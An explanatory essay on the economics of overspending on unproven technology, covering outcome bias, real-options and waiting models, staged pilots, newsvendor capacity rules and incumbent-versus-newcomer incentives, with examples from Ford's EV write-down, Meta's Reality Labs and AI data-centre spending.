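# Why firms rationally overspend on speculative technology: hedging, option value and learning-curve arguments

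## What it means to overspend on an unproven technology

A speculative technology is one whose returns nobody can yet show, such as a new kind of vehicle or a network that has no customers so far. Firms put large sums into them, often from the profits of an older business, and later write off much of the money, removing from their accounts the value of assets they no longer expect to earn back their cost. Some of these firms are badly run, but many are not, and economists have worked out several reasons why a competent firm might spend this way on purpose.

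Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earned an operating profit of $83.3 billion in 2025, even after a loss of $19.2 billion at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, which had revenue of $2.2 billion (Meta, 2026). The division has lost about $80 billion since late 2020 (Fortune, 2026). Ford had less profit to absorb its losses. In December 2025 it announced charges of about $19.5 billion as it gave up several larger electric vehicles (Ford, 2025). That was more than its reported operating income for the previous three years, as Denning pointed out in *Will Ford's Massive EV Charge Be Another Dead End?* (2025). Spending on artificial intelligence is now far larger. In *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, Chang (2026) put the 2026 capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more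 than $720 billion. Nobody can yet call that money wasted. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

### Three meanings of overspending

People who call such spending excessive may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

*Waste in hindsight* is spending that turned out not to pay, whether or not it was a good bet when the firm made it. *Private overinvestment* is spending that lowers the firm's own expected value, given what was known at the time. *Collective overinvestment* is total spending above the level that would maximise the joint gain of the firms, or of society. It can happen even when every firm in the industry makes its best available choice.

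Ford's retreat raises all three questions, but we can answer only one of them from the size of the charge. Ford blamed lower-than-expected demand, high costs and regulatory changes, and Transport Topics' *Ford to Suffer $19.5 Billion Hit Tied to EV Reduction* treated the charges as an admission that the company had built far too much battery capacity. That is a judgment in hindsight, whereas whether Ford privately overinvested depends on what its managers could reasonably expect when they ordered the plants. Several months before the announcement, its chief executive, Jim Farley, had said that ending the federal tax credit would halve the American market for electric vehicles, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Ford CEO Jim Farley said Trump would halve the EV market*. Farley therefore knew by then how much the business depended on the subsidy, but we cannot tell from his remark how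 likely Ford's managers had thought a repeal was when they committed the money.

Ford's accounts alone can't show whether the industry as a whole overspent. Reuters' *Ford's $19.5 billion EV writedown signals tough road ahead for legacy carmakers* (2025) reports that carmakers "wholeheartedly embraced" electric vehicles early in the decade and then pulled back. If each planned for a large share of the same buyers, the industry could end up with too many factories even though each plan looked sensible on its own. The answer also depends on whose gains one counts, because a glut that ruins carmakers may benefit their customers by lowering prices.

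A firm can overspend rationally if its spending proves wasteful in hindsight, or adds to a collective glut, but did not lower the firm's own expected value when it made the decision. "Rational overspending" would be a contradiction if overspending always meant private overinvestment.

### Net present value, sunk cost and risk

The usual measure of expected value is net present value, which is expected future receipts minus costs, all discounted to today. Discounting reflects that money is worth less the later it comes. At 10 per cent a year, $110 due in a year counts as $100 now. When receipts are uncertain, the firm uses their probability-weighted average. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest when the net present value is zero or more.

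*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build, makes one widget a year forever and costs nothing to run. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with even odds, and stay there. The average price is therefore $100 in every year, and at a discount rate of 10 per cent, $100 a year starting now has a present value of $1,100. Subtracting the $800 cost leaves a net present value of $300.

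The firm will never earn exactly that $300. If the price rises, the receipts turn out to be worth $1,600 and the firm gains $800. If the price falls, they are worth $600 and it loses $200. A firm that makes this good bet therefore has an even chance of having to explain a loss to its shareholders. A bad bet can also make a firm look shrewd. If the factory had cost $1,200, its net present value would have been minus $100 and building it would have been private overinvestment, but the firm would still have had an even chance of gaining $400.

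An investment with a positive net present value can still be a private overinvestment. In Pindyck's example, a firm can wait a year and build only if the price rises. He calculates that the opportunity is then worth $386 today, so a firm that builds at once gives up $86 of expected value. The investment should be compared with the best alternative the firm had. Waiting may not be an alternative if, for example, a competitor is about to enter a market that has room for only one firm.

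Waiting has value here because the $800 is a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover once it is spent. Pindyck gives the example of a steel plant, which can make only steel. If demand for steel falls, the plant loses value, and the only likely buyers are other steel companies with the same problem. Many costs are only partly sunk. Ford plans to use spare vehicle-battery capacity in Kentucky to make storage systems for data centres and the power grid. This would recover some of what it spent there, though it also expects to invest roughly $2 billion more in the new business. Ford expected only about $5.5 billion of its $19.5 billion in charges to involve cash, because a write-down largely records that money already spent has bought less than the firm had hoped.

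Once a cost is sunk, it should not affect what the firm does next. The owner of the widget factory may regret having built it when the price drops to $50, but should keep running it because it still brings in $50 a year at no expense. Similarly, a firm can be right to put new money into a project that has already lost a great deal, if that money earns more than it costs. Outside critics therefore find it hard to distinguish a firm that is sensibly finishing a disappointing project from one whose managers cannot admit a mistake.

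Pindyck assumes that investors can diversify away the uncertainty about widgets. People who hold small stakes in many companies lose on some and gain on others, so they need no extra return for the uncertainty at any one company. They do want an extra return for holding a project that is likely to fail when their other investments are failing too. A project that pays off when its owner's other income collapses is worth more to that owner than its average receipts suggest.

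### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Decision analysts consider the difference between a good decision and a good outcome elementary, but other people accept it in principle and then ignore it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge medical decisions, including a physician's decision to perform a heart operation. The operation would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. The students knew the odds and were told to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from minus 3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and minus 0.05 when the patient died.

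The sample was only twenty students, and each saw both versions of the story, which probably shrank the effect because many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The gap was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations depending on whether the physician or the patient had made the choice. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64, though that estimate is imprecise. Baron and Hershey also found the bias with monetary gambles, and there is no obvious reason why people who write about a company the day after a write-down should be free of it.

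Outcomes still provide some evidence, and Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate uses for it. Someone who does not know what the decision maker knew can take a bad result as a hint that the risks were foreseeable, and if the result is the only information available, a bad decision is a reasonable first guess. People can also learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions. Once the facts known at the time are available, a single loss at one firm adds little evidence of either kind.

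### Why a sound firm might spend early

A firm may buy a stake in a new technology as insurance against the technology destroying its present business. If that never happens, the money is no more wasted than the premium on a house that doesn't burn down. Economists call such an investment a hedge because it pays off when the rest of the business does badly. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, states the case for the large technology companies starkly, saying that falling behind threatens a firm's existence while overinvesting costs it only money. That argument alone would justify almost any sum, so a firm also has to ask how likely the threat is and whether its stake would really pay out, since it could spend heavily and still lose its market. Shareholders may also hedge, and *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) attributes part of the high price of AI shares to investors who want partial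 cover in case AI leaves them worse off.

Early spending on a pilot plant or research programme can also give a firm the option to make a much larger investment later. Pindyck likens an investment opportunity to a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. If the project gains value, the firm goes ahead, and if not, it loses only what it paid for the opportunity. A firm that spends on this reasoning should expect many of its small projects to fail, and a perfect record would suggest that it was trying too little. But the reasoning applies when a small investment makes a large one possible. When the first investment is large and irreversible, the same theory favours waiting, as in the example of the $800 widget factory.

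The remaining argument is that early spending builds skill. In many industries the cost of making a unit falls as cumulative output grows (the learning curve), so a firm may lower its later costs by selling its early units at a loss. Practice also helps engineers to recognise and use other people's discoveries, an ability that economists call absorptive capacity and that a latecomer cannot buy quickly. Pindyck counts technological knowledge, built up over time, among the main sources of a firm's investment opportunities. The early losses are a poor investment, though, if rivals can copy the method or hire the engineers away, because those rivals then share the benefit without having borne the losses.

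The same spending can also have less flattering explanations. Managers may want to run a larger organization, overrate their chances, copy other firms, or fail to consider that competitors may be planning the same thing.

### What evidence can settle

A large loss by itself is consistent with all of these accounts. Choosing between them requires knowing what the managers thought the odds were, which researchers can estimate in several imperfect ways.

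Theorists assume the costs, probabilities and rivals a firm faces, then work out what it would do to maximize its own profit. They can thereby prove that heavy spending with frequent failure need not be a mistake. They can also find the conditions under which individually sound choices add up to too much spending across an industry. But theory alone cannot establish that any real firm faced the odds in the model.

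Laboratory experiments are the cleanest test of private overinvestment, because the experimenter sets the odds and can tell whether a participant has spent too much before the outcome is known. They are also the test least like a firm's actual decisions. Participants usually play for small sums, for about an hour, in a game whose rules have been explained to them, while managers facing a new technology have to guess both the odds and the rules.

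Researchers can average out luck by studying many companies, which gives them the run of similar decisions that Baron and Hershey had in mind. This works only if luck differs from firm to firm. Carmakers selling in the United States all faced the loss of the same tax breaks, so electric-vehicle write-downs at ten of them may provide little more evidence about management quality than a write-down at one. Profits are also a misleading measure of collective overinvestment, because one firm's gain may simply be a rival's loss.

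Researchers can use surveys and interviews to learn what outsiders don't know about the decision makers' reasons and expectations, but this depends on candid answers. Baron and Hershey concede that judging decisions by their results makes most sense when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew, as an executive with a budget to defend does.

Historians can read plans and forecasts written before anyone knew the result, and can follow a whole industry through a boom and its aftermath, long enough to measure the idle capacity and see who eventually used it. Their difficulty is choosing cases, because failures tend to get more attention than successes. Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well, and books about famous busts leave out the bets that looked just as reckless at the time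 but succeeded.

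## Theory: when uncertainty is a reason to wait and when it is a reason to spend

Uncertainty about a new technology is a reason for a firm to wait if the firm will learn what it needs to know simply as time passes, but it may be a reason to spend sooner if the firm can learn only by spending. Economists worked out the case for waiting first, and that case makes early spending harder to defend.

### The option to wait

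Bernanke argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. McDonald and Siegel expressed a comparison of this kind as a formula in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982).

In the widget example all the uncertainty disappeared after a year, whereas in McDonald and Siegel's model it never does. A firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. It knows what V is today, but V then moves up and down at random. The standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes is the volatility, σ. The firm chooses a trigger value, C, and invests on the first day that V reaches it. A higher trigger brings a larger profit, C − I, but the firm has to wait longer for it and may wait forever. On average, the delay shrinks the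 profit by a factor of (V/C)^b, where b is a number greater than 1, so the opportunity is worth

(C − I) × (V/C)^b.

Suppose that the project costs 100, is worth exactly 100 today, and that b is 2. With a trigger of 150 the opportunity is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22. With a trigger of 200 it is worth 25, and with a trigger of 300 it is back to 22. The best trigger is 200, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. For any b, setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives the rule: invest when

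V/I reaches b/(b − 1).

The value of b depends on how volatile the project is and how much the firm loses by waiting. In Pindyck's version of the model, b is the positive root of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

Here r is the risk-free interest rate and δ is the payout rate, the yearly income a firm gives up by waiting, as a share of the project's value. Pindyck sets both at 4 per cent, which simplifies the equation to b(b − 1) = 0.08/σ². With a volatility of 20 per cent, b is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With a volatility of 40 per cent, b falls to about 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. Pindyck regards volatilities of 20 and 30 per cent as conservative for many projects.

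If a project costs $100 million and is worth $150 million, building it now brings an expected gain of $50 million. At 20 per cent volatility, the opportunity is worth $56 million to a firm that waits for the right moment, so building now is private overinvestment that forgoes $6 million. At 40 per cent, it forgoes nearly $29 million. The value of an unproven technology is likely to be more volatile than that of an ordinary factory, so the best-known result in real options theory, that volatility makes waiting more valuable, is an argument against spending early on the technology.

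The case for waiting weakens when a firm gives up more by waiting. If the payout rate is 8 per cent instead of 4, the required value at 20 per cent volatility drops from 2 times the cost to about 1.4. McDonald and Siegel also consider an innovator who could suddenly lose the opportunity to a competitor's better or cheaper product. In their model, this risk works like a higher interest rate and makes the firm less willing to wait. With Pindyck's original figures, a 10 per cent yearly chance of losing the opportunity would lower the required value to about 1.5 times the cost.

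Even when a cost is sunk, a firm has no reason to wait if it has nothing to learn, as Trigeorgis and Reuer point out in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management* (2017), drawing on Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

Greater uncertainty makes an opportunity to invest more valuable but discourages the firm from using it. Pindyck suggests that this may explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and uncertainty about future prices grew, paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. He does not test this interpretation. The theory can still justify spending, since a lease is also an expense, and most of the leases a company holds may never produce oil.

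### When only spending reveals the answer

In the models above, the firm learns about the project whether or not it spends anything. This assumption is reasonable for the price of oil or widgets, but a firm cannot learn whether its own prototype works by watching the market.

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates two reasons why a firm may not know what a project will cost. Input-cost uncertainty comes from wages, material prices and regulations, which change regardless of what the firm does. Technical uncertainty is about how difficult the project will be, which the firm can find out only by doing it.

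He gives a small example of each. In the first, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with even odds. Investing now yields 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, yields an average of 60 cents, ignoring interest. In the second, the firm must spend $1 on a first phase, which has an even chance of completing a project that pays $2.80. Otherwise the project needs a second phase costing $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so a firm that had to promise to finish would lose 20 cents on average. But a firm that is free to stop would never pay $4 to receive $2.80, so it risks $1 for an even chance of $2.80 and gains 40 cents on average. Waiting would not help, because the firm would know no more next year than it does today.

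Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, call these opposing forces the delay effect and the resolution effect. Their example is a drug company, which cannot find out whether a drug will pass its trials without running them. They use Pindyck's model to vary how much of the uncertainty is technical. When all of it is external, greater uncertainty makes the firm more reluctant to invest. When all of it is technical, and ignoring interest, the firm should begin if the expected remaining cost is below (1 + ½σ²) times the payoff. With σ at 0.4, it should begin even if it expects the project to cost up to 8 per cent more than the payoff. Somewhere between these extremes the two effects cancel. They propose this as a reason research spending falls less than equipment spending in recessions.

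The resolution effect is larger when a cheap test comes before an expensive commitment. Suppose a pilot costs $10 million and a full build costs $100 million. The product has a 20% chance of being worth $200 million and is otherwise worth nothing, and the pilot reveals which. A firm that builds at once pays $100 million for something worth $40 million on average, an expected loss of $60 million. A firm that runs the pilot first pays $10 million for a 20% chance of making a $100 million profit on the build. That chance is worth $20 million, so the firm gains $10 million on average.

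If the product is instead worth $400 million with a probability of 0.1, its average value is still $40 million, but the pilot becomes a better investment.

| $ million | Worth 200 with probability 0.2 | Worth 400 with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the product | 40 | 40 |
| Expected gain from building at once | −60 | −60 |
| Expected gain from a pilot, then building only if it succeeds | 10 | 20 |
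| Share of pilots that fail | 80% | 90% |

The expected gain doubles because the firm can lose no more than the $10 million pilot, however bad the product is, while its profit grows with the size of a success. The pilot with the higher expected gain is also more likely to fail. If a firm ran ten of these longer-shot pilots, with independent results, its expected gain would be $200 million, but there would be about one chance in three that all ten would fail.

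These figures overstate the pilot's value because they assume it always gives the right answer. If it also led the firm to build one in eight of the worthless products, the wasted spending would wipe out the whole expected gain of 10 in the first column. This might well happen in practice, for instance if the pilot's customers are enthusiasts who are easier to please than the general public.

### Growth options and imperfect competition

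When the firm pays for the pilot, it buys a right that economists call a growth option. Smit and Trigeorgis note in *Real Options* that research often appears to have a negative net present value if one counts only its direct cash flows, because most of its value lies in products that the firm may decide to launch.

Smit and Trigeorgis use a gold mine to show how to value the right to invest later. The mine holds 14,000 ounces and costs $4.5 million to develop. At today's price of $300 an ounce it is worth $4.2 million, so developing it now would lose $0.3 million. In a year the price will be either $450 or $200, with even odds. A firm with a one-year licence would develop the mine at the higher price, for a profit of $1.8 million, and otherwise let the licence lapse. After allowing for interest and the riskiness of gold, Smit and Trigeorgis value the licence at $0.78 million. A firm would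 therefore do well to buy it for $0.5 million, even with a 50% chance of never developing the mine.

One can use the market price of gold to work out what a licence to mine it should cost. Smit and Trigeorgis concede that most research has no such price, so the value of the option depends on an estimate of what the finished project would sell for. That estimate often comes from people who want the funding, and if it is too optimistic, the formula will overvalue the option.

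A mining licence also excludes other firms, but many growth opportunities are open to several firms at once. Trigeorgis and Reuer observe that one firm's entry can then destroy much of what the others would gain by waiting. As a result, uncertainty can encourage early investment instead of discouraging it.

Suppose a market will be worth either $100 million or $200 million, with even odds. Serving it requires a $50 million plant, which a firm can build after it learns the market's size. A firm that invests early in its technology and reputation will capture 60 per cent of the market's value. A firm that waits will face established rivals and capture only 10 per cent, which is never enough to justify the plant. After paying for the plant, the early investor makes either $10 million or $70 million, an average of $40 million. The early investment is therefore not worth making if it costs $50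 million.

Now suppose that the market will be worth either nothing or $300 million. Its average value is the same, but in the bad case the early investor does not build the plant, and in the good case it makes $130 million. The investor's average payoff is now $65 million, which is more than the $50 million early investment, so the greater uncertainty has made a bad investment worthwhile.

That happened only because the firm had so much to lose by waiting. If a latecomer could capture 50 per cent of the market, waiting would be worth $25 million in the calmer market and $50 million in the riskier one. The head start would add just $15 million in either market, so the firm should hold off spending in both.

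Kulatilaka and Perotti's *Strategic Growth Options* (1998) makes the general argument that, under imperfect competition, a firm that invests early can become strong enough to keep rivals out or make them accept a smaller market share. If that advantage is large, uncertainty raises the value of investing early more than the value of waiting. Such preemption may benefit the firm while harming the industry.

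The size of the advantage is hard to estimate. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) warns that models combining options with competition are very sensitive to quantities that nobody can measure accurately for many important opportunities. In the example above, the right decision in the riskier market depends on whether a latecomer would get a tenth of it or half, and executives can easily convince themselves of the lower figure.

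### Deploying, piloting or waiting on AI

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026) applies these ideas to companies deciding whether to adopt AI in their own operations. AI is improving quickly, so a system installed today may soon be out of date, but a company that does nothing will not have learned how to use better systems when they come.

The model has two dates. The company's yearly surplus from using AI is its own skill, k, multiplied by the quality of the technology, which is m today and an uncertain M at the second date. (A scale factor is set to 1 here.) Installing a full system costs I, which the company cannot recover. With f as the discount factor and E for an expected value, the company's choices are worth:

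- **Deploy now:** km − I + f(k + d)[m + ρ(E[M] − m)]. The company earns a surplus immediately and gains skill d from running the system. But the installed system captures only a share, ρ, of later improvements in the technology.
- **Wait:** f × E[max(kM − I, 0)]. The company sees how good the technology has become and deploys it only if that is profitable.
- **Pilot:** −p + f × E[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0)]. The company pays p for a trial that earns nothing but adds ℓ to its skill, and then makes the same choice as a company that waited.

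Greater uncertainty, meaning a wider spread in M around the same average, makes waiting and piloting more valuable because the company can decline to deploy if the technology performs poorly. It does not change the value of deploying now, because that commits the company whatever the outcome.

Faster progress can be a reason to put off deployment. In Tewari's illustrative figures (k = 0.8, m = 1, I = 2, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4, p = 0.12 and f = 0.95), suppose that an installed system can absorb 70 per cent of later improvements. If the company expects the technology to improve from 1 to 1.8, deploying now is worth 0.28, a pilot 0.12 and waiting 0.01, so it should deploy. If it expects an improvement to 2.4, deploying is worth 0.68, a pilot 0.73 and waiting 0.16, so it should run a pilot first. This is because a system installed today would miss 30 per cent of the extra progress, while a company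 that had run a pilot could install a new system later and capture all of it, using skills gained from the pilot.

A pilot beats waiting when it costs no more than the discounted expected value that the added skill brings to the later decision. The company in this example should pay up to 0.22 for the pilot if progress is slower and up to 0.69 if it is faster, because skill in using the technology is worth more when the technology is better. But the skill has to remain useful when the next model arrives. Learning which data a task needs and how to check the output will probably remain useful, whereas an impressive demonstration built around one model's quirks may leave ℓ close to zero, making the pilot worse than doing nothing.

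Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject. Anyone can check the mathematics, and it does not simply favour buying more AI. However, he chose the figures to show each policy doing best in some case, and did not estimate them from real companies. He also assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot, and that an easily upgraded system costs no more than one that is hard to upgrade.

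The model's largest omission is how rivals respond to each other. Tewari accounts for rivals only by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of waiting or piloting, so the model does not cover cases where each company's delay depends on what the others do. The model is also limited to companies that use AI. A company building data centres to supply AI faces a different decision because it spends most of its money on the full build and comparatively little on pilots.

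### The stopping problem

In every example so far, the firm stops when the news is bad. Adner and Levinthal doubt that real firms do this reliably. They argue that a sequence of investments is not an option merely because it comes in stages, since a firm that always funds the next stage has not limited its losses.

A share option has a fixed expiry date, and its holder can see the share price but cannot change it. A manager developing a new technology has no such date and can always try to improve the result. If a prototype fails, the engineers can ask for another year. If customers reject it, the sales team can look for different customers. No failure proves that a project couldn't have succeeded with more time and money, a problem Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure".

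The people best placed to judge a project also tend to have the most to lose from ending it. One more closure may hardly matter to an executive overseeing twenty projects, but it may put that project's manager out of a job. Adner and Levinthal report that one technology company had a "death row" of projects that it had formally recognised as needing to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

Even a short delay in closing failed pilots can turn a good bet into a bad one. In the first version of the $10 million pilot, the expected gain was $10 million and 80 per cent of pilots failed. If the firm gives each failed pilot another $10 million round and none recovers, the expected gain falls to $2 million. With two extra rounds, the firm loses $6 million on average, although a forecast that assumed prompt closure would still show a $10 million gain.

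Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set the deadline, target market and technical goals in advance. They admit that firms doing this could miss valuable discoveries, because firms often make them while failing at their original goal. They therefore think options reasoning suits overseas factories and technology licences better than open-ended product development, where its enthusiasts most want to use it.

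McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (2004), reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can also change a project's scale, delay it or redirect it to another market. In their view, an investment has option value if it creates future choices and gives the firm preferential access to them. They object to holding a firm to a stopping rule written on the first day, because the firm has learned more since then. If a firm cannot bring itself to close failing projects, they blame bad management rather than the theory.

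McGrath and her colleagues' best example is a team she advised in 2001, which was planning a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth on the assumption that millions of devices would use it within three years. The team decided instead to start with small markets where customers would pay to solve an existing problem, and to expand only once the main uncertainties had cleared up. The company later folded the project into an existing business and closed it as a separate venture. McGrath and her colleagues say the smaller initial commitment made this change of course easier. This is a single case reported by the adviser, and we don't know what would have happened under the original plan.

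The case also seems to me to support both sides. The team redirected its project, as McGrath and colleagues would want, but it had first limited what it could lose, and somebody was willing to end the venture.

In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) answered that their critics were treating a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation. A firm has to close projects late to leave room for discoveries, and it will miss some discoveries if it closes projects efficiently.

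Later work has not settled the matter. Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2014), in *Real Real Options*, largely side with the sceptics, arguing that the standard theory assumes better information and more disciplined managers than firms have, and so values flexibility at far more than firms can gain from it. If they are right, a manager who trusts the theory will invest too much. Ten years later, Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, still saw unresolved challenges in how to value real options and when to use them.

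McGrath and colleagues are right that a firm can profit from changing direction, but their definition is so broad that almost any corporate project would qualify. It gives little help in distinguishing sound speculative investments from unsound ones. Adner and Levinthal's test is stricter and easier for outsiders to apply. They expect firms that really use options reasoning to abandon projects earlier and more often than other firms, and researchers can check whether this happens.

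### What makes an expense an option

An expense has to buy something the firm could not get as cheaply later, such as a legal right (a patent or a lease, for example) or knowledge and skill that rivals cannot readily copy. Trigeorgis and Reuer caution that a collection of small, unrelated projects may give a firm nothing of this kind, even if its managers call it an "options approach".

The firm must also remain free to decline the larger investment. It should be able to learn something important before making that investment, and be prepared to act on a disappointing answer. It therefore needs a date or a result that would end the project, preferably judged by someone whose career does not depend on the project. The firm can revise this rule as it learns, but it should justify the cost of each extension separately. If the answer would arrive just as soon without the spending, and the firm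 would lose little by waiting, it should wait.

Finally, the firm should pay no more for a perfectly informative pilot than the probability of success multiplied by the profit from the later investment. That limit is $20 million in the first staged bet and $30 million in the longer shot. At $25 million, the first pilot would be private overinvestment even if it happened to succeed.

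## Theory: spending as insurance against being left behind

The case for waiting assumes that a firm can catch up later at a cost it can bear. But if customers it can't serve go elsewhere and stay there, having too little capacity may cost the firm much more than having too much. In that case, it should build more than it expects to need, even if it learns nothing by doing so. The right amount of extra capacity depends on how unequal the two losses are, and one can calculate it for a single firm that takes its rivals' plans as given.

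### The newsvendor rule

A newsvendor must decide in the morning how many papers to buy, without knowing how many people will want one. He loses what he paid for each unsold paper, and the profit on each sale he misses because he has run out. *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) credits one of the first formulations of this problem to Arrow and colleagues in 1951. The same reasoning applies when a firm must build a factory or data centre before it knows the demand.

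Let Cu be the cost of having one unit too few and Co the cost of having one too many. Suppose that a firm has planned K units and is considering one more. If demand turns out to be higher than K, the extra unit saves Cu. Otherwise it stands idle and costs Co. With P for probability, the unit is worth adding as long as

Cu × P(demand > K) is greater than Co × P(demand ≤ K).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the firm should stop when

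P(demand ≤ K) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

If a shortage costs three times as much as idle capacity, the right-hand side is 3/4. The firm should build for the 75th percentile of demand, which means it will have idle capacity in three outcomes out of four.

Suppose demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 units, each idle unit costs $1 million, and each unit of unmet demand costs $3 million. A firm that builds 50 units, enough for average demand, loses an average of $50 million from shortages and idle capacity combined. If it builds 75, the average loss falls to $37.5 million, although average idle capacity rises from 12.5 units to about 28. Comparing the plans by equipment use alone would therefore favor the smaller one, despite its higher average loss.

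Van Mieghem (2003), in *Capacity Management, Investment, and Hedging*, gives the example of a company that makes two models of disk drive. Each model needs its own assembly line, but they share a testing facility. The company expects to sell 300,000 of each but is unsure of the mix. Its best plan is to build two lines that can each assemble 350,000 drives, with testers for only 600,000 in total, so it can never run both lines at full capacity. The extra assembly capacity costs $2.5 million and raises expected profit by $6.25 million. Even so, a manager has to persuade his superiors to pay for equipment "known in advance to be never fully utilized", as Van Mieghem puts it.

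The company doesn't buy extra testers, because they cost about three or four times as much per drive as assembly equipment. Enough capacity to meet demand in every scenario would cost another $11 million and bring in another $10 million on average, a private overinvestment of only $1 million.

Figures in Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, allow a rough estimate of Cu and Co for AI data centres. A rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building and cooling, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack. Suppose that an idle rack is a total loss and a missing one costs the company only the profit it would have earned. The company should then build for between the 30th and 55th percentiles of demand if racks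 stay useful for one year, and between the 77th and 85th if they last three.

The answer is also sensitive to the rental price. If a glut halved rents, the three-year range would drop to between the 52nd and 69th percentiles. The newsvendor rule does not always justify building heavily, and a company that applies it at today's prices may build too much if its rivals are doing the same. However, the estimate leaves out the loss of customers who never come back and any damage that falling behind does to the company's existing business, which would favour building more.

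### Does an incumbent have more at stake than a newcomer?

Economists have found a reason for established firms to spend more than newcomers on a new technology, and a reason for them to spend less. One might expect them to spend more because, unlike newcomers, they have an existing business to lose.

Suppose a company has no competitors and earns $100 million a year. A new process would raise its profit to $120 million. If a newcomer got exclusive rights to the process instead, the newcomer would earn $50 million and the established company's profit would fall to $40 million.

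If no one else can develop the process, the established company gains only $20 million from developing it, while a newcomer could gain $50 million. Arrow (1962) made this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Shapiro's *Competition and Innovation* says that a secure monopolist that lowers its costs "will merely replace itself". Economists call the resulting loss of incentive the replacement effect.

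The comparison changes if the newcomer will get the process unless the established company gets it first. The established company then earns $120 million a year if it wins and $40 million if the newcomer does, so winning is worth up to $80 million a year to it, but no more than $50 million to the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982, using a model in which whoever spends most on research wins the patent. The established company can outbid the newcomer because a monopolist earns more ($120 million) than two competing firms earn together ($90 million).

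Most real cases lie somewhere between the two. If p is the probability that a rival will get the process when the established company does nothing, the company gains 20 + 60p million dollars a year from getting it, where 60p is the insurance. In this example, the established company has more to gain than the newcomer if p is above one half, and less if p is below.

The incumbent's advantage disappears when the new technology would wipe out its business. That threat can justify heavy spending by the incumbent, but the technology justifies at least as much spending by a newcomer. Suppose that the process would earn $200 million a year for whoever owned it and leave the other firm with nothing. A newcomer would gain the full $200 million. The incumbent would gain 100 + 100p million dollars, where p is the chance that it would otherwise lose its present $100 million. This is never more than the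 newcomer's gain, because the new profit replaces money the incumbent might have kept. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) reports a similar result that Jennifer Reinganum proved in 1983. When spending improves the odds of a discovery without guaranteeing it, and the discovery makes the old technology worthless, the incumbent invests less than its challenger.

The incumbent has the stronger incentive when the new technology would compete with the old one instead of making it obsolete, when a rival is likely to develop it soon, and when the incumbent can keep that rival out by spending more. As Gilbert explains, the 1982 result requires that the biggest spender almost certainly wins, that its patent blocks every other way into the market, and that the incumbent starts as a monopolist. Unproven technologies seldom meet all these conditions. When many similar firms already share a market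 and the improvement is small, a newcomer may be willing to pay more for it than any of them. With new products, however, an incumbent has a further advantage, because it may be able to sell the old version to some customers and the new one to others.

An incumbent may also be able to let someone else take the risk and then buy the result. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell their patent rights, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. A firm that could license the technology or acquire its inventor at a reasonable price has less need to spend early as insurance. But it risks facing a high price, since the inventor will know how badly it needs the technology.

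### Why the firm should insure when its shareholders can

An investment is a hedge only if it pays off when the rest of the business does badly, and spare capacity often doesn't. A data centre for AI earns most when demand for AI is high. It may be a hedge for a search company that expects AI to take away its advertising. A company that only rents out AI chips already depends on that demand, so each new data centre adds to its exposure. Van Mieghem describes the newsvendor solution as the riskiest capacity plan. Even the search company has no hedge if AI ruins its old business and a competitor wins the new one.

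Suppose a firm does have a true hedge. Its business will be worth $100 million if a new technology fails and $40 million if it succeeds, and the two outcomes are equally likely. For $10 million it can buy a stake that pays $20 million if the technology succeeds and nothing otherwise. With the stake, the firm would be worth $90 million if the technology fails and $50 million if it succeeds. The average is $70 million with or without the stake, so the stake reduces risk without adding value.

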